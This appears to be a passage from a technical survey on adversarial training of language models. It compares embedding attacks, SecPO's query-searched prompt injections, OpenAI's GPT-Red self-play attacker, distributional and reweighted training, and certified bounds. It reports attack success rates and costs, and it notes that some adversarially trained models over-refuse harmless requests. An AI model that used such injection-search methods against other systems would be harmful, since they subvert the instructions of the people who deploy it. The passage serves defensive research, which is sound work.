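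The training data pair each harmful prompt x with a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes ŷ most likely. Training then minimises

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(good reply | ordinary prompt).

The first term favours the refusal and the second penalises the harmful reply. The third comes from ordinary conversations and keeps the model from refusing everything.

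Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that R2D2 needed about 128 times as much computation as CAT for each attack and 299 times as much for the whole training run. CAT also made models substantially more resistant to attacks written in real text, although it used only attacks on embeddings during training. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's model often refused harmless requests in the chat format that users normally get.

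Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations inside the network instead of the embeddings. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) targets unanticipated failures, and Xhonneux and colleagues note that in some cases the method helped a model forget triggers planted in its training data. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives the heavy computation required for token search as the reason for perturbing embeddings.

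### Why an embedding attack gives neither bound

An attack's loss is a lower bound on the maximum loss only if the attack searches the perturbation set, and an embedding attack searches a different set. Suppose the small network from earlier sections reads one token with embedding x, so the margin is again 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(−x). The original token is at x = 0. The attacker may replace it with one other token, while the embedding attack may move x by up to 0.5.

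| The other token | True worst loss over real tokens | Highest loss within 0.5 of the original | Loss found by PGD starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.313 | 0.474 | 0.201 |
| x = −1 | 1.313 | 0.474 | 0.201 |

When the other token is at 1, the highest loss in the embedding region is above the true maximum, because the region contains x = −0.5, which is not a token. When the other token is at −1, the highest loss in the region is below the true maximum, because the region doesn't reach that token. PGD adds a second error because it ends at x = 0.5 instead of −0.5. Someone who sees only the attack's loss can't tell which case applies.

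Searching a region that contained every allowed token would give an upper bound on the loss, but only if the search found the exact maximum. CAT adds two further mismatches. It keeps the number of tokens fixed, while many text attacks add some, and its attack makes one particular harmful reply more likely, which is not quite the same as maximising the training loss. Xhonneux and colleagues mention an attack that would make the safe reply less likely, but leave it for later work.

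CAT's resistance to attacks in real text therefore needs an explanation. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the training perturbation radius grows. Their proof covers linear transformers, a simplified architecture, learning linear regression from examples in the prompt. The result makes it plausible that robustness transfers from embeddings to inputs, but gives little indication of how much transfers in a real language model. The theory also led to a penalty on uneven singular values of the embedding matrix, which improved the trade-off between robustness and usefulness on six real models.

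### Training against an attacker that searches by query

Another substitute for the maximum is a search in which a second language model writes attacks, then writes new ones based on the target's responses. The search uses real text, so it avoids the mismatch between embeddings and tokens. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) used it to train models to resist prompt injection.

Chen and colleagues started from an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign, which puts trusted instructions and untrusted text in separately labelled messages and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the untrusted text. All its training injections come from a fixed template. In a static test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, six prewritten injections per case succeeded on 98.1 per cent of cases without the defence and 1.8 per cent with it. An adaptive search that could try up to 800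 injections per case, using earlier results to guide later attempts, succeeded on 89.1 per cent of cases with the defence in place.

If the judging is right, both figures are lower bounds on what an unrestricted attacker could achieve, and the static one is almost uninformative. Like Meta-SecAlign, most of the published defences that researchers tested in 2025 failed against adaptive attacks.

#### The search during training

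Chen and colleagues ran a search for each of 19,157 training examples. In each round, an attacker model wrote eight candidate injections, the model in training responded to each, and a judge model scored how far it obeyed them. The attacker then used the scores to revise its candidates. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the trainer trained the model on the injection with the highest score, whether or not it had worked. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors.

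#### The new loss

Meta-SecAlign uses DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common way to teach a model to prefer one reply to another. Here the good reply follows the user's instruction and the bad one follows the injected instruction. Let a model's preference R be the log-probability it gives the good reply minus the log-probability it gives the bad one. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), the same function as for two-class margins, with

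m = β × (R of the new model on the injected input − R of the undefended model on the injected input),

where β is a constant, set to 0.1. DPO therefore compares the new model with a model that the injection has already misled. SecPO changes only the second term, which becomes the undefended model's preference on the clean input, before anyone added the injection.

Suppose the undefended model has a preference of 50 on the clean input and −50 on the injected one, and training has so far brought the new model's preference to 0. Under DPO, m is 0.1 × (0 + 50) = 5, so the loss is only 0.007 and the example has almost no further influence on training. Under SecPO, m is 0.1 × (0 − 50) = −5 and the loss is 5.007. SecPO's gradient points in the same direction as DPO's but is about 150 times as large. SecPO therefore concentrates training on the examples where the injection misled the undefended model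 most.

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from an ideal model that would respond to an injected input exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean one. The derivation assumes that the preference labels follow a particular statistical model, and they acknowledge that their fixed pairs of replies may not fit this assumption. The support for the loss therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

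#### How much each change contributes

The table gives success rates for three attacks that were not used in training. For the first two, a case counts as broken if any of up to 800 attempts works. The third uses an attacker trained separately against each finished model, with ten attempts per case.

| Model and attack | Fixed injections, DPO | Searched injections, DPO | Searched injections, SecPO |
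|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, evolutionary search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tree search | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained attacker | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, evolutionary search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tree search | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained attacker | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

On Llama, better training attacks cut the evolutionary search's success rate to a third, and the new loss then cut the remaining rate by more than half. On Qwen, the loss contributed more than the attacks did. These comparisons don't include the new loss with fixed injections, so we can't tell how much the loss would achieve by itself.

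Neither change made the models noticeably less useful. On six benchmarks without attacks, the three Llama models averaged 47.3, 47.1 and 47.5 per cent, and the Qwen models averaged 88.4, 88.5 and 89.1 per cent.

To save computation, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on injections that the search had found against Llama, rather than searching for Qwen's own worst inputs. With the new loss, Qwen still ended up about as robust as Llama. This is odd if we think of training as approximating an inner maximum. A varied collection of strong attacks may matter more than a search against the current weights.

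They judged attacks more carefully than most. An attack counted as successful only if all nine votes, cast by three judge models, were that the model had obeyed the injection. They checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that this rule made no mistakes. The benchmark's official test, which looks for a particular word in the reply, wrongly counted 67 attacks as successful. It would match "cat" inside "indicate", for example.

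The protection also carried over to AI agents that use tools, although the training data contained no such tasks. With up to 800 attempts on each of 80 test cases, attacks succeeded in 78.8 per cent of cases against Meta-SecAlign on Qwen and 8.8 per cent against SecPO. The SecPO figure represents only seven cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.6 to 17.2 per cent. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. Chen and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may still defeat the model, as they have earlier defences.

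#### The failed trial of embedding attacks

Chen and colleagues also tried an embedding attack that needed less computation. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each training injection, optimised them for five or ten steps and trained with DPO. None of the six versions beat training on fixed text injections. In static tests, their attack success rates ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for fixed injections. One of the two versions that reached 2.2 per cent scored 25.9 per cent on a knowledge benchmark, compared with 46.7 per cent for fixed injections.

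This is weaker evidence against CAT than it may look. CAT slightly alters the embeddings of existing tokens, while this attack added new tokens. The trial also did not use the SecPO loss, and its results cover only static injections, which are a poor guide to robustness, as we just saw. The trial does show that good results against jailbreaks need not carry over to prompt injection.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

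In a search by query, the attacker starts with no practice against the target. The alternative is to train the attacker too, rewarding it whenever it succeeds. Chen and colleagues considered this almost infeasible outside the largest AI companies. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes such an attacker, trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against a varied group of defender models, all learning at the same time. In each simulated task, a specification lists what GPT-Red can control, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earn theirs for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so they gain nothing by refusing the task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

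In prompt-injection scenarios that differed from its training tasks, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 84 per cent of the time, while human testers did so 13 per cent of the time. Rando and colleagues had written in early 2025 that people still found better attacks than automated methods did, but that was no longer true on this test.

Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This figure measures robustness only to the attacker that supplied the training attacks, which can be misleading, as catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers showed. A similar collapse seems unlikely here because GPT-Red's attacks are far more varied than those produced by a single gradient step, and the test used new scenarios. Still, a stricter test would train a new attacker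 against the finished model, as in Chen and colleagues' third attack.

OpenAI reports a less striking result for another class of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered. The attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI says only that it now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 per cent of the time.

The 0.05 per cent is also an average over single attempts, whereas Chen and colleagues count a case as broken if any of 800 attempts works, so the two papers' headline rates are not comparable. If every attempt had an independent 0.05 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 800 attempts would be 1 − 0.9995^800, or about 33 per cent. Attempts on the same task are not independent, and failures probably cluster in a few tasks, so the true figure could be much lower.

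Chen and colleagues' agent test is a rough outside check on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained with precursors of GPT-Red. Their search broke the model in 11.3 per cent of the 80 cases. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many requests, and says that automated testing will continue while the model is in use.

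### Is the inner search the weak point?

Better attackers help only if models are vulnerable because the inner search is poor. In February 2026, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Adversarial training takes a fixed set of prompts and minimises the average of the worst loss near each one. A better search estimates each worst loss more accurately, but the prompts may still be a poor sample of what people can write. Adversarially trained models can refuse a request in one form and comply with an ordinary rewording of it, which suggests that poor sampling is a serious problem.

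Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), first widens the data. For each type of harmful request, a text generator writes 1,000 variants of the prompt. The trainer keeps the 16 that work best against the original model, then runs CAT's embedding attack on them. The table shows attack success rates on Llama3-8B. MixAT combines token and embedding attacks during training.

| Training | Most successful of four other attacks | Prompts from the generator | Any of the five attacks |
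|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Wider data, no embedding attack | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% |

The claim that coverage was what was missing is only partly right, because CAT's attack and the wider data each fix a weakness that the other does not. Using either one alone leaves a rate of 88 per cent, while combining them lowers it to 36 per cent.

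DAT's advantage also depends heavily on one attack, whose test prompts come from the same method that produced DAT's training data, although the requests come from a different benchmark. Without that attack, CAT's combined rate is at most 17 per cent and DAT's at most 18, the sums of their rates on the other four attacks. The experiment shows that existing methods miss a large class of natural prompts, but it doesn't show that DAT would do equally well on a class absent from its training data.

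The gain depended on which variants were kept, not just on the amount of data. When Hu and colleagues kept the 16 least effective variants instead of the 16 most effective, 39 per cent of generated attacks failed instead of 78. Both CAT and DAT also made the model more reluctant to answer harmless requests that sounded suspicious, reducing the share it answered from 66 to 46 per cent.

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If the loss always lies between −M and M, and the generator differs from real language by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1, then the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the true average. Any two numbers between −M and M differ by at most 2M, so this bound is useful only when ε is well below 1, and the experiments do not measure ε. The theorem is also about the exact worst-case loss near each prompt, which the embedding attack only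 approximates.

WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves both the data and the attack alone and changes how training averages the losses. Instead of the plain average, it uses approximately

τ × log(average of e^(loss/τ)),

where τ sets how strongly the hardest examples dominate. Take four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The plain average is 2, and the hard example supplies a quarter of the weight in the update. With τ = 1, the expression gives 3.67 and the hard example has 95 per cent of the weight. With τ = 10, it gives 2.16 and the hard example has 33 per cent. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

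The gains were largest where the original method had failed most often. For CAPO, a variant of CAT that needs no ordinary conversations, WARDEN cut the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44.12 to 20.63 per cent. For CAT on the same model, the rate fell from 10.00 to 5.62 per cent. One version reached zero on Llama-3-8B, but the resulting model answered only 65 per cent of harmless queries. The tests used 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 points of an attack's success rate.

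Reweighting can't solve the coverage problem because it can only add weight to prompts already in the training set. It may still combine well with DAT, which supplies new prompts.

### What could serve as an upper bound

None of these training methods provides a certificate. Rando and colleagues doubt that principled guarantees are possible as long as attackers can use any text and nobody can formally define harm. Existing proofs for text avoid this problem by restricting the perturbation set, the task, or both.

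#### Word substitutions

In 2019, Jia and colleagues showed how to use IBP to train classifiers against an attacker who may replace each word only with a synonym from a fixed list. For each word, their method finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its permitted synonyms, then passes all the boxes through the network together. If each of 100 words has eight synonyms, one pass covers 9^100 texts, or about 10^95. The result is an upper bound on the loss because every permitted text lies inside the boxes. The bound is often loose because the boxes also contain many points that are not words.

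*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* applied such bounds to small two-layer networks that classify film reviews. For normally trained networks, the bounds proved nothing under synonym substitution. Attacks showed only that true robust accuracy was at most about 50 per cent, so it could be anywhere from zero to that figure. With IBP training, the bounds gave proofs for many reviews. These proofs cover only swaps from the list, not rewording or added sentences, and they apply to a choice between labels rather than the safety of a free-form reply.

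#### Long contexts

That November 2026 work was mainly meant to certify predictions no matter how much text comes before the document. It covers state-space models and related recurrent networks, which compress all their input so far into a fixed-size memory. For some of these, one calculation can bound the effect of a passage repeated any number of times, with synonyms swapped independently in each copy.

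Training for this exposed a weakness in upper bounds that resembles gradient masking. Suppose a memory unit keeps a share a of its value at each token and takes in a share 1 − a of new input. With a = 0.9999, the unit reaches only 5 per cent of its final level after 512 tokens. A bound computed on 512-token documents therefore includes little of the unit's effect, and training can lower the bound by slowing the unit down, even though the full effect still appears over a long enough context. The bound is valid for short documents but does not cover long ones. Computing it for every number of repetitions at once fixes this.

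With that remedy and a limit on how long units retain information, one type of network classified 83.7 per cent of reviews correctly. Certificates covered every number of repetitions for 72.2 per cent of reviews, only 2.8 points fewer than for the reviews alone. But after 4,096 tokens of other text, these networks retained no detectable information about the review. When the preceding text could be any sequence of just eight chosen tokens, the method certified no reviews, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker who can write freely.

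#### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check in 2023. It certifies a prompt filter rather than the language model. Suppose an attacker may append up to 20 tokens to a harmful prompt. The procedure runs the filter on the full text and on the 20 shorter versions made by deleting the last token, the last two, and so on. One of these versions must be the original prompt, so if the filter recognises the original as harmful, the procedure is certain to catch the altered version too.

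This proof works for a filter of any size, which is an advantage over IBP. But the guarantee applies only to harmful prompts that the filter already recognises, so it doesn't cover a harmful request in entirely new words. The filter also has 21 chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check becomes enormous, since there are more than 10^20 ways to delete exactly 20 tokens from a text of 100.

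#### Relaxed adversarial training

In 2019, Christiano and Hubinger proposed a more ambitious idea, relaxed adversarial training. An adversary may be unable to write down an input that would make a model behave unacceptably, perhaps because the input depends on some future event, so the adversary would describe a class of situations instead. An overseer would then judge whether the model would behave unacceptably in any of them. As with a relaxation in certified training, finding no failures would prove that none exist if the descriptions covered every real input and the overseer never missed a failure.

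Both conditions are very demanding. The overseer would need to predict a model's behaviour on inputs that nobody has written, which probably requires a much better understanding of the model's internals than IBP provides. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* credits posts by Christiano and Hubinger, and the activation changes it trains on can be seen as a crude version of such descriptions. But the training method finds those changes by gradient search within a limited region, so it can miss failures in the same way as CAT.
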